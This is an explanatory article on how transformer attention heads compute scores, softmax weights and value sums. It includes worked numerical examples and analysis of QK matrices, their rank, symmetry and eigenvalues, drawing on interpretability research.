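# How attention heads work: bilinear scores, softmax weights and linear aggregation of values

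## What does an attention head compute?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. For each position in a text, a head compares the vector at that position with the vectors at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of those vectors. Everything else in a standard transformer works on one position at a time, so a model can use a name from the first line of a document to predict a word in the fortieth line only if some head carries the information across.

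*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 40 layers with 32 attention heads each for Mistral-Small-24B, or 1,280 heads in total, and 88 layers with 96 heads each for Mistral-Large, or 8,448 in total. All the heads in a model run the same short computation but differ in the numbers in their matrices.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as common words, prefixes and punctuation marks. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some models have much larger vocabularies, including OpenAI's two open-weight models, which have 201,088 tokens (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The model uses the tokens so far to compute the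 probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The network handles only numbers, so it first replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, the token's embedding. The vector that represents position i at a given layer is called the hidden state, x_i. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, used d = 512 in its base model; gpt-oss-120b uses 2,880. Before the first layer, the hidden state depends only on the token and, in some designs, its position, so "bank" starts with the same embedding in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

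A stack of layers, 36 in gpt-oss-120b, then revises these vectors. Each consists of an attention layer, which holds the heads, and a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. Each of these two parts computes a vector of length d and adds it to the hidden state. At any depth, the hidden state is therefore the token embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Researchers commonly say that a head "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a number for each token in the vocabulary, and the model computes its probabilities from these numbers.

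Most of what happens inside a head is linear. A function f is linear if f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y) for all vectors x and y and all numbers a and b. A matrix W with m rows and n columns represents a linear map from vectors of length n to vectors of length m. Applying one such map after another amounts to multiplying once by the product of their matrices:

W_2 (W_1 x) = (W_2 W_1) x

The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this among its preliminaries. It is elementary, and much of the analysis of attention heads depends on it.

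### The steps of one head

A head has four matrices, and training sets all their entries. Three of them turn a hidden state into a shorter vector:

q_i = W_Q x_i (the query)

k_i = W_K x_i (the key)

v_i = W_V x_i (the value)

Each of these matrices has d_head rows and d columns, where d_head is the head dimension. In gpt-oss-120b the head dimension is 64, so each matrix compresses 2,880 numbers into 64. The names suggest a lookup, and *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* explains the query as the information needed at a position, the key as what is available at a position, and the value as the content itself. This explanation is helpful, but the arithmetic doesn't require the vectors to play these roles, and training can put anything into them that improves the predictions.

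To compare position i with position j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the products) and divides by the square root of the head dimension:

s_ij = q_i^T k_j / sqrt(d_head)

This number is the score of position i on position j. It can be positive, negative or zero.

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by √d_head in a footnote. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two matching entries also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the dot product, a sum of d_head such products, has variance d_head. With a head dimension of 64, the dot products have a standard deviation of 8. Without the division, two keys whose dot products lie one standard deviation apart would get weights in a ratio of e^8, about 2,981 to 1. Dividing by 8 reduces the ratio to e, about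 2.7 to 1.

Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, the weights would barely respond to small changes in the scores, leaving almost no signal for training. They were trying to explain why an older scoring method had outperformed unscaled dot products at large head dimensions. The independence assumption fits a network at the start of training better than a trained one, whose queries and keys may have become related.

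The head then applies a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. During training, a model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, so the tokens it has to predict are already in the input. A head that could attend to later positions would simply copy the answer. Implementations set the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The mask also lets a model that is generating text compute the keys and values of old positions once and keep them in memory, because nothing at an earlier position depends on later tokens.

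Softmax turns the scores that remain into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + ... + exp(s_ii))

The weights of one query position are non-negative and sum to one. The head's attention pattern is the table of weights for all pairs of positions in a text. Unlike a weight, a score is meaningful only relative to the other scores for the same query position. A score of 0 is large if all the others are −5 and small if they are all 5.

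Finally, the head adds up the values of the positions it can see, each multiplied by its weight, and the output matrix W_O, with d rows and d_head columns, brings the sum back to the full length d:

r_i = A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + ... + A_ii v_i

output at position i = W_O r_i

The model adds this output to the residual stream at position i. Real models also normalise the hidden state before a head uses it and incorporate token order into the scores. Both change the numbers a good deal, but not the order of the steps.

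"Attention Is All You Need" writes the same computation for all positions at once as softmax(QK^T / sqrt(d_k))V, with each vector as a row instead of a column. Krishnamurthy uses columns but notes that code usually uses rows because of how software libraries lay out memory.

An attention head's computation grows with the square of the text's length, because the head scores each position against every position before it. OpenAI extended the dense layers of gpt-oss to a context length of 131,072 tokens, at which a single head scores about 8.6 billion permitted pairs.

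### A head small enough to check by hand

Take d = 2 and d_head = 1, with three positions whose hidden states are x_1 = (1, 0), x_2 = (0, 1) and x_3 = (1, 1), all of them column vectors. The head's matrices are

W_Q = [1, 0], W_K = [0, 2], W_V = [1, −1], W_O = (1, 0)^T

The head dimension is 1, so each query, key and value is a single number. The query is the first entry of the hidden state, the key is twice the second entry, and the value is the first entry minus the second. Scaling by sqrt(1) = 1 doesn't change the scores. The computation for position 3, whose query is 1, is as follows.

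| Position j | Hidden state | Query | Key | Value | Score of position 3 on j | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.063 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.468 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.468 |

The weights come from exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) = 7.389. The total is 1 + 7.389 + 7.389 = 15.778, and dividing by it gives 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468 (the missing thousandth is rounding). The weighted sum of the values is

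r_3 = 0.063 × 1 + 0.468 × (−1) + 0.468 × 0 = −0.405

The output matrix turns this into the vector (−0.405, 0). Adding that vector to the residual stream changes the hidden state at position 3 from (1, 1) to (0.595, 1).

Position 3 gives equal weight to itself and position 2, but its own value is 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. Position 1 has a score of 0 but still contributes a little.

The other two positions are quicker. Position 1 can see only itself, so its weight there is 1 whatever the score, and the head writes (1, 0). Position 2 has a query of 0, which makes both of its scores 0. A zero query does not switch the head off. It makes the head spread its weight evenly, here 0.5 and 0.5, and the values 1 and −1 then cancel, so the head writes (0, 0). The full attention pattern, with dashes where the mask applies, is this:

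| Query position | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

The hidden states come from a toy example in Krishnamurthy's paper, which uses different matrices and omits the scaling. In that example, position 3 gives the same three vectors weights of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The attention pattern depends on both the head and the text.

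### Several heads in one layer

A single head has one set of weights per position. If it gives most of its weight to the previous token, it has little left for the subject of the sentence, and it averages what it collects from both into one short vector. Vaswani and colleagues cite this averaging as their reason for running several heads in parallel. They used eight, each with a head dimension of 512 / 8 = 64, which kept the total computation close to that of one head at full width. In later designs, the head dimensions don't always add up to the width of the hidden state. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 64 heads of dimension 64 in each layer, 4,096 in total, but a hidden state of 2,880.

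In the original description, the heads of a layer look entangled. The layer stacks the vectors r from all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as letting each head write separately. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and the rules of matrix multiplication give

[W_O^1, W_O^2, ...] (r^1; r^2; ...) = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + ...

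where the superscripts number the heads and the semicolons stand for stacking. Suppose the small head above shares its layer with another, whose result at position 3 is 0.5 and whose output matrix is (1, 1)^T. The stacked vector is (−0.405, 0.5). The combined output matrix has the rows [1, 1] and [0, 1], and the product is (0.095, 0.5). Adding the separate outputs, (−0.405, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), gives the same vector.

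Implementations usually use the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster than many small ones. The sum is much more convenient for understanding a model, since it gives each head its own contribution that a researcher can measure or remove. *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) uses this form for its layer equation, which adds a sum over 32 heads to the residual stream. Each head's term has its own output matrix and is multiplied by a masking factor that can drop the head.

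The outputs of heads in the same layer add exactly, but later layers process the sum non-linearly. The effect of removing two heads on the model's final prediction therefore may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Four matrices become two

The query and the key never appear in the output except through their dot product. Substituting their definitions into the score gives

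s_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) / sqrt(d_head) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / sqrt(d_head)

The two matrices in the middle always occur together, so Elhage and colleagues multiply them into one, the QK matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K:

s_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j / sqrt(d_head)

The same move works on the other side. The weights are plain numbers and W_O is linear, so W_O can go inside the sum, where it meets W_V. Their product is the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head's output at position i becomes

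A_i1 W_OV x_1 + A_i2 W_OV x_2 + ... + A_ii W_OV x_i

W_QK determines where a head attends, and W_OV determines what each attended position adds to the head's output. For the small head, W_QK has the rows [0, 2] and [0, 0], and W_OV has the rows [1, −1] and [0, 0]. The score x_3^T W_QK x_2 is 2, as before. W_OV maps the three hidden states to (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), and their sum, weighted by 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468, is (−0.405, 0).

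No practical implementation computes a head with the merged matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the idea "horribly inefficient", since the merged matrices are much larger than the ones they replace. In gpt-oss-120b, the W_Q and W_K of one head have 184,320 entries each, while their product would have about 8.3 million. The merged matrices are useful for analysis because many different pairs of query and key matrices have the same product. Two heads with the same W_QK assign the same scores to every text, even if their queries and keys look nothing alike.

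The merged form also makes it easy to see Krishnamurthy's point that the hidden state enters the computation three times, as query, key and value. Doubling all the hidden states in the example quadruples the scores of position 3, from 0, 2, 2 to 0, 8, 8, because each score contains two hidden states. The weight on position 1 falls from 0.063 to less than 0.001. The values double as well, and the head's output becomes about (−1.0, 0), roughly two and a half times what it was. A linear function's output would have exactly doubled. The head's output would also exactly double if the weights stayed the same, so all of the non-linearity comes from how the head computes its weights.

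### Where the formula came from

Attention scores are older than the transformer. Early neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Around 2015, Bahdanau and colleagues let the system use its hidden states for all the source words each time it produced a new word. They computed the score with a small neural network, which transformed two hidden states, one from the source sentence and one from the translation, then added them and passed the sum through a non-linear function.

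Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler scores. One of them, called "general", was h_t^T W_a h_s, where h_t is the current hidden state on the target side, h_s is a hidden state on the source side and W_a is a learned matrix. A softmax over the source positions turned the scores into weights, and the system took the weighted average of the source hidden states. Their best single English–German system used the general score and reached 20.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. BLEU had risen from 18.1 to 19.0 when they introduced the general score and, in the same step, replaced attention to the whole sentence with attention to a small window, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the score. Treating unknown words separately added the remaining 1.9 points.

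Luong and colleagues' attention already had much of the modern head, but it compared hidden states from two different sentences. These came from a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. They averaged the hidden states without a value matrix and learned W_a directly as a single matrix.

Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrent network and used attention within a single text as well as between source and translation. They replaced the single matrix with separate query and key matrices, and added the scaling, the value and output matrices, and the parallel heads. They argued for dot products over additive scores mostly on grounds of speed. The two have similar theoretical complexity, but dot products are faster in practice because hardware and software are very good at multiplying matrices.

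In 2021, Elhage and colleagues merged the query and key matrices back into one, which gave Luong's general score with W_QK / sqrt(d_head) in place of W_a. W_QK can have rank at most d_head, a limit that W_a did not have. They used the algebra, which they did not present as new, to analyze small trained models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks.

Krishnamurthy's review summarizes an attention head as "bilinear—softmax—linear". The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_i when x_j is fixed and linear in x_j when x_i is fixed. Softmax then converts the scores into weights for a linear sum of the values. The review also calls the score a "bilinear similarity kernel", which is a stronger claim that holds only if W_QK has properties the formula does not guarantee.

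The design has lasted unusually well. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes that DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are still structurally similar to GPT-2, from 2019. The main change to the heads themselves is that several now often share one set of keys and values. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 59 documented releases from 14 model families and found that the designs of whole models have grown more varied, with some layers replacing softmax attention with methods that compress the past into a fixed-size memory. Yet the 11 high-performing open-weight models they compared still use explicit retrieval from stored tokens. Most of the sparse variants, in which a position attends to only some of the earlier ones, still apply softmax to the positions they select.

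## What does merging queries and keys into one matrix reveal?

A head's query and key matrices contain more numbers than are needed to determine its scores. In gpt-oss-120b, the two matrices of one head have 368,640 entries in total, and a researcher could vary them in 4,096 independent ways without changing any score. Multiplying them into W_QK removes this redundancy and leaves a bilinear form, which mathematicians have known how to decompose since the nineteenth century.

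A bilinear form is a function B that takes two vectors, returns a number, and is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Every bilinear form can be written as B(x, y) = x^T M y, where the entry in row a and column b of the matrix M is the value of B on the a-th and b-th coordinate vectors. A head's score is the bilinear form with M = W_QK / sqrt(d_head), to which some models add bias terms and position encodings.

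For the small head from the previous section, W_QK has the rows [0, 2] and [0, 0]. Its only non-zero entry is in row 1, column 2, so the score of i on j is twice the product of the first entry of x_i and the second entry of x_j.

Bilinearity also lets us split a score into parts. Since x_3 = x_1 + x_2, the score of position 3 on itself is the sum of four scores: x_1 on x_1 (0), x_1 on x_2 (2), x_2 on x_1 (0) and x_2 on x_2 (0). The total is 2, as in the earlier table. In a real model, each hidden state is a sum of everything earlier layers have written, so a score splits the same way into one term for each pair of parts. Methods that trace scores to learned features depend on this.

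### Query and key coordinates have no fixed meaning

Take any invertible matrix G with d_head rows and columns. Replace W_Q by G W_Q, and W_K by G^-T W_K, where G^-T is the transpose of the inverse of G. The merged matrix is then

(G W_Q)^T (G^-T W_K) = W_Q^T G^T G^-T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

so every score on every text stays the same. For the small head, G is just a number. With G = 3, the queries triple and the keys shrink to a third. In general G has d_head² entries, which is where the 4,096 comes from. If the rows of W_Q are linearly independent, and those of W_K are too, there is no further freedom: any two pairs of matrices with the same product differ by some G.

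This makes it hard to interpret queries and keys directly. For example, the seventeenth entry of a head's query might be large on proper nouns, but a different choice of G could spread that entry over all the others without changing what the head does.

Angles between queries and keys also depend on the choice of G. The query (1, 0) and the key (1, 1) have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.71. If G multiplies the query's first coordinate by 10, the key's first coordinate is divided by 10, and the vectors become (10, 0) and (0.1, 1). The dot product is still 1, but the cosine drops to 0.10. Anyone who plots queries and keys in one space and interprets the distances between them therefore needs a reason to prefer one G over the others.

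In practice, some models rotate or normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product, which restricts G to choices compatible with those steps. Training also adjusts W_Q and W_K separately, so two heads with identical scores can begin to produce different scores once training resumes.

### Pairs of directions

W_QK has d rows and d columns, but its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d_head, because queries and keys have only d_head entries. For a head in gpt-oss-120b, at least 2,816 of the 2,880 independent directions in the hidden state therefore have no effect on the key side, so adding a vector along one of them to x_j there changes no score on j. At least as many have no effect on the query side, though they may be different directions. In the small head, the second entry of a hidden state does not affect the query, and the first does not affect the key.

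The singular value decomposition finds the directions that do count. It writes W_QK as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W_QK = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

There are at most d_head pieces. The singular values σ are positive numbers in descending order, the vectors u all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors v. The score becomes

s_ij = [σ_1 (u_1^T x_i)(v_1^T x_j) + σ_2 (u_2^T x_i)(v_2^T x_j) + ...] / sqrt(d_head)

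Each term pairs a query-side direction u with a key-side direction v. It raises the score if the component of x_i along u and the component of x_j along v have the same sign, and lowers it if their signs differ. G doesn't affect the decomposition, which starts from the merged matrix. If the singular values are all different, the decomposition is unique except that the signs of a u and its v can be flipped together. The small head has a single term, with σ = 2, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1).

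To see how many of these pieces a trained head uses, O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, measured the spread of the singular values in 9,512 heads from fourteen language models. The measure was the participation ratio, (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...)² / (σ_1⁴ + σ_2⁴ + ...), which is 1 for a single piece and d_head if all the pieces are equally strong. The median was 48.5, in models with head dimensions of 64, 80 or 128, and fewer than 1% of heads scored below 2. Judged by their weights alone, most heads use a good share of their available rank.

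Measurements on actual inputs can look different. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the decomposition to transformers whose positions are patches of an image. It separates each interaction into parts tied to the layer, the patch's position and the patch's content, then averages the strength of each singular piece over many images. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, a few of the top pieces account for most of the interaction. The two results would be compatible even if the models were the same, because a piece with a large σ adds nothing to a score if the hidden states have no component along its u. The weights alone therefore can't show which pieces contribute most to the scores.

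*Beyond Components* (2025) applies the same decomposition to language models and assigns distinct functions to single directions within a head rather than to the whole head. It appends a constant to each hidden state so that the matrix also includes the bias terms. I expect some of these directions to mix several properties, because the decomposition forces the vectors u to be perpendicular, and training doesn't require the properties a head compares to have perpendicular directions.

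Researchers can also edit a model by changing these pieces. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) weakens the strongest pieces of W_QK in models that process both images and text, aiming to reduce false statements about the images. It changes only the query matrix, W_Q. This is enough because weakening a piece is equivalent to shrinking the hidden state along u before W_Q acts on it. Leaving W_K unchanged is useful in models where several heads share one key matrix, because changing that matrix would affect all of them.

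### What low rank costs

For a text of n positions with no causal mask, the full table of scores is X^T W_QK X / sqrt(d_head), where the columns of X are the hidden states. The table's rank is also at most d_head. The logarithm of a weight is the score minus a number that depends only on the query position, so the table of log-weights has rank at most d_head + 1. Most attention patterns have log-weights of rank n, so once n exceeds d_head + 1, a single head can't produce them, whatever its matrices contain. A causal mask loosens this limit but doesn't remove it, because the weights of the second half of a text on the first half form a table with no masked entries.

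Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved an early version of this limit in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*. If the head dimension is at least n and the hidden states are linearly independent, some W_Q and W_K produce any desired pattern of positive weights. The proof sets the scores to the logarithms of the desired weights, then uses the independence of the hidden states to solve for the matrices. If the head dimension is below n, no head can produce certain patterns for some hidden states. Their counterexample has two positions, whose hidden states are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second position's query is zero, so it must divide its weight evenly, as position 2 does in the small head.

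They connected the theorem to a practical observation about BERT-large, a 2018 model with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. Splitting that width among more heads makes each head smaller. With the parameter count fixed at 336 million, going from 8 heads to 16 and then 32 lowered the model's F1 score on the question-answering test SQuAD from 90.89 to 90.61 and 90.45. With 8 heads, the head dimension is 128, the same as the text length for most of BERT's pre-training. Adding heads makes the dimension smaller than that length, so the theorem's condition fails. The decline is consistent with the theorem, but it is less than half a point, and three settings can't rule out other explanations.

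Later models make it doubtful that modeling language requires anything like this condition. gpt-oss-120b has a head dimension of 64 and a context length of 131,072, about two thousand times larger, so a single head can produce only a small fraction of the possible attention patterns over a long text. Evidently, either the patterns that help predict text are far from arbitrary, or many heads in many layers make up for what one head can't do.

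Other tasks do run into the limit. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, trained transformers on in-context regression. Each prompt lists random vectors x_1, x_2, ..., each followed by the value of w^T x_i, where w is a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict this value for the last vector. Comparing whole vectors by their dot product x^T y helps with this task, and the dot product is the bilinear form of the identity matrix, which has full rank. Six-layer transformers with 8 heads failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the input vectors.

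Kuang and colleagues then replaced W_QK with a structured matrix called a block tensor train, a product of block-diagonal matrices and fixed reorderings. It has full rank but few parameters. At width 256, its smallest version has 8,192 parameters, compared with 65,536 for an unrestricted matrix. A model of width 256 with 8 of these heads learned the task. Standard attention with a single full-width head needed a width of 512, and standard attention with 8 heads hadn't learned the task even at that width.

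Language modelling, they write, does not seem to suffer from the bottleneck. In one experiment, they gave distant pairs of positions less rank. In texts of 1,024 characters, the score for two positions in opposite halves used only 32 query and key coordinates, and the number rose in steps to 64 for positions in the same block of eight. Standard models used 64 for every pair. At equal compute, the modified models reached a lower loss at all four widths tested. The models were small, with six layers and widths of at most 768, but if rank were scarce in language modelling, halving it for the most distant pairs should have hurt performance.

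When a task needs more rank than a head has, the head must approximate. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) considers targets that are symmetric similarities. The best head of dimension k keeps the k directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, by a classical theorem on low-rank approximation. If rotating a sphere leaves the target unchanged, these directions come in blocks of 3, 5, 7 and so on, with equal eigenvalues inside each block. Whole blocks fill the head exactly only if its dimension is 3, 8, 15 and so on. At any other size, the best head must favour some directions over others, even though the task treats them equally. The result holds when the attention weights are nearly even. For sharply peaked weights, the paper leaves the matter to experiment.

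### Does a high score mean that two vectors are alike?

In the small example, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their dot product, the usual measure of similarity, is 0. Yet x_1 scores 2 on x_2, while x_2 scores 0 on x_1 and x_1 scores 0 on itself. (The mask hides one of the two orders in any given text, but the formula gives a value for both.) These scores would be odd for a measure of similarity, because x_1 would resemble x_2 more than x_2 resembles x_1, and x_1 would not resemble itself.

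Prediction often requires this asymmetry. For example, a head that matches closing brackets to opening ones needs a high score when the closing bracket supplies the query and the opening bracket supplies the key, but not the reverse. The score measures similarity in the special case where W_K equals W_Q. It is then the dot product of two vectors that have gone through the same transformation, so it is the same in both directions, and a vector's score with itself is never negative.

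To see how far a head is from this special case, split its matrix in two:

W_QK = S + T, with S = (W_QK + W_QK^T) / 2 and T = (W_QK − W_QK^T) / 2

The symmetric part S contributes equally to the score of x on y and the score of y on x. The contribution of the antisymmetric part T changes sign when x and y swap, so T adds nothing to the score of a vector on itself. For the small head, S has the rows [0, 1] and [1, 0], and T has the rows [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. The score of x_1 on x_2 is 1 + 1 = 2, and the score of x_2 on x_1 is 1 − 1 = 0.

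*Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* interprets S as mutual similarity of content and T as directional attention. The symmetric part S is mutual, but it favors similar vectors only along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Along those with negative eigenvalues, it steers attention away from similar vectors. In the small head, S has eigenvalue +1 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1), so the vector (1, −1) scores −2 on itself.

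### Why the signs always balance

O'Desky proved that S nearly always has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues. Under a mild condition, it has d_head of each, and the rest are zero.

A short way to see why starts from the score of a vector x on itself. Leaving out the scaling, this is x^T S x, because T contributes nothing. It is also q^T k, the dot product of x's own query and key, and elementary algebra turns that into a difference of squares:

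x^T S x = ¼ |q + k|² − ¼ |q − k|²

Each term on the right is a sum of d_head squares. The condition is that every combination of a query and a key occurs for some x, which means that stacking W_Q on top of W_K gives a matrix of rank 2 d_head. The 2 d_head quantities inside the squares can then vary independently. By Sylvester's law of inertia, every way of writing a symmetric form as a sum and difference of independent squares has the same numbers of plus and minus signs. The eigenvectors of S provide one such way, so S has d_head positive and d_head negative eigenvalues. O'Desky's proof instead uses the rank of W_QK to show that S has at most d_head eigenvalues of each sign, and then shows that S has rank 2 d_head.

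For the small head and x = (a, b), the query is a and the key is 2b, so the self-score is 2ab. This equals ¼ (a + 2b)² − ¼ (a − 2b)², which has one squared term with a plus sign and one with a minus sign.

The condition requires the head dimension to be at most half the width of the hidden state. When it is, matrices filled with random numbers satisfy the condition with probability one. The condition fails if W_K = W_Q, because there are then no negative eigenvalues.

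O'Desky checked all 9,512 heads in the fourteen models, which ranged from Pythia-70M with 48 heads to OPT-13B with 1,600, and found equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in every head. The theorem also holds for a head that has learned nothing, so the count doesn't indicate how a head behaves. A GPT-2 head that Migliarini described in 2025, which seemed to suppress attention to its own token, has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. Migliarini had reported that 33 of 64 were negative and suggested that these caused the suppression, but those 64 were only the largest in absolute value.

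### Balanced signs, unbalanced sizes

The theorem fixes the number of eigenvalues of each sign, but not their sizes. The small head has query matrix [1, 0] and key matrix [0, 2], which give S eigenvalues of +1 and −1. Changing the key matrix to [1.8, 0.872], which has the same length but points in nearly the same direction as the query matrix, changes the eigenvalues to +1.9 and −0.1. There is still one of each sign, but the head now behaves almost like a similarity. The negative eigenvalue reaches zero only when the two matrices point in exactly the same direction.

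To describe the sizes, O'Desky gives each head a profile of four shares that add up to one. The first is the antisymmetric part's share of the matrix's squared size (the sum of its squared entries). The second is the share in which positive and negative eigenvalues of S offset each other when each list is sorted by size. The third and fourth are the surpluses on the positive and negative sides. The original small head has the profile (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the turned one has (0.095, 0.095, 0.81, 0). Heads with random matrices cluster tightly around (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so a surplus on either side comes from training.

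O'Desky sorted the heads by this surplus, and counted a head as near balance if the surplus made up no more than 2% of the squared size of S. Some of the results:

| Model | Heads | Positive surplus | Near balance | Negative surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 144 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| OPT-125M | 144 | 79.2% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 960 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,280 | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
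| All fourteen models | 9,512 | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

Most heads lean towards attraction, but the models differ too much to call this a general property of attention heads. GPT-2 and OPT-125M, for example, look quite different even though they have the same number of heads, head dimension and width.

In thirteen of the fourteen models, the profiles also gather near those of rank-one matrices, even though the participation ratios show that the heads are far from rank one. This is partly because a head's sorted positive and negative eigenvalues are roughly proportional to each other, but why training makes them so is unknown. O'Desky considers the profiles useful for classifying heads, but says they don't identify what a head computes.

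The eigenvalues of W_QK are easy to confuse with those of S, but the two sets can differ widely. For the small head, both eigenvalues of W_QK are zero, while those of S are +1 and −1. x_3 still scores 2 on itself, so a vector can attract itself even when W_QK has only zero eigenvalues. The two sets always have the same sum because the diagonal of T is zero. An eigenvalue of W_QK describes what happens when the matrix maps a vector to a multiple of itself, but a head only uses the matrix between two vectors.

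### What training does to the symmetry

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, asked where symmetry in W_QK comes from. Their argument starts from the derivative of a score. Leaving out the scaling, the derivative of x_i^T W_QK x_j with respect to W_QK is x_i x_j^T, a matrix of rank one. A training step therefore changes W_QK by a sum of such matrices,

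β_ij x_i x_j^T, added up over all pairs in which position i may attend to position j

where the number β_ij expresses how much a higher score of i on j would have improved the prediction.

The derivation of this formula leaves out the softmax and treats W_QK as if training adjusted it directly. Real training adjusts W_Q and W_K instead, so each pair contributes β_ij (W_Q^T W_Q x_i x_j^T + x_i x_j^T W_K^T W_K). Both terms still have rank one, but the current W_Q and W_K distort them.

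The training task determines which pairs appear in the sum. Encoder models such as BERT have no causal mask and learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so a pair of words can contribute both x_i x_j^T and x_j x_i^T. If β_ij and β_ji are about equal, the two terms add up to a roughly symmetric matrix. Saponati and colleagues estimate that this applies to about a quarter of the pairs, because BERT-style training hides only some of the words. Decoder models, which include GPT and nearly all current chatbots, predict the next token from earlier ones, so each pair contributes in only one order and nothing pushes the sum towards symmetry.

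For decoder models they also predict that a few columns of W_QK will grow much larger than the rest. Columns belong to the key side, so a large column gives one coordinate of the attended hidden state an outsized influence on the scores. This prediction needs stronger assumptions, including that most tokens serve as context more often than as the prediction target. Every pair contains one context token and one target, so the totals over the whole vocabulary are equal, and the assumption can hold for most tokens only if a minority are targets much more often than they are context.

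To test the predictions, they defined two scores. The symmetry score compares the squared sizes of S and T and is meant to run from −1 for an antisymmetric matrix to 1 for a symmetric one. (The formula as printed has an extra factor of 2, which doesn't fit that range.) The small head scores 0, since its S and T are equally large. The directionality score compares the total length of unusually large rows with that of unusually large columns, and is negative if columns dominate. These are median values over the layers of some of the models:

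| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-7B | decoder | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | decoder | 0.03 | −0.17 |

The evidence that encoders and decoders differ in symmetry is convincing. The difference holds across many model families, although ModernBERT, an encoder, comes close to the decoders. It also appeared when Saponati and colleagues trained the same 12-layer architecture as an encoder and as a decoder, so differences in design can't explain it.

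I trust the directionality results less. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has one of the most extreme values in the list, at −0.79. LLaMA3-8B appears twice, with values of −0.65 and 0.01. The directionality score also depends on the coordinate axes of the hidden state, whereas rotating those axes leaves the symmetry score unchanged.

A model's heads can have some symmetry even when its symmetry score is near zero. Saponati and colleagues computed one matrix per layer, the sum of W_QK over all its heads, and the parts of different heads can cancel in that sum. O'Desky looked at heads individually, in decoder models only, and found that between 76% and 99% of the heads in each model were more symmetric than random matrices would be. The argument from training order doesn't explain this mild preference for symmetry.

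Saponati and colleagues tried to exploit the symmetry of encoders. They trained small BERT-style models that started either with independent random W_Q and W_K or with W_K equal to W_Q. Training could then change the two matrices freely. They measured the speed-up as how much less training, as a fraction, the symmetric model needed to reach the final loss of the model with independent matrices.

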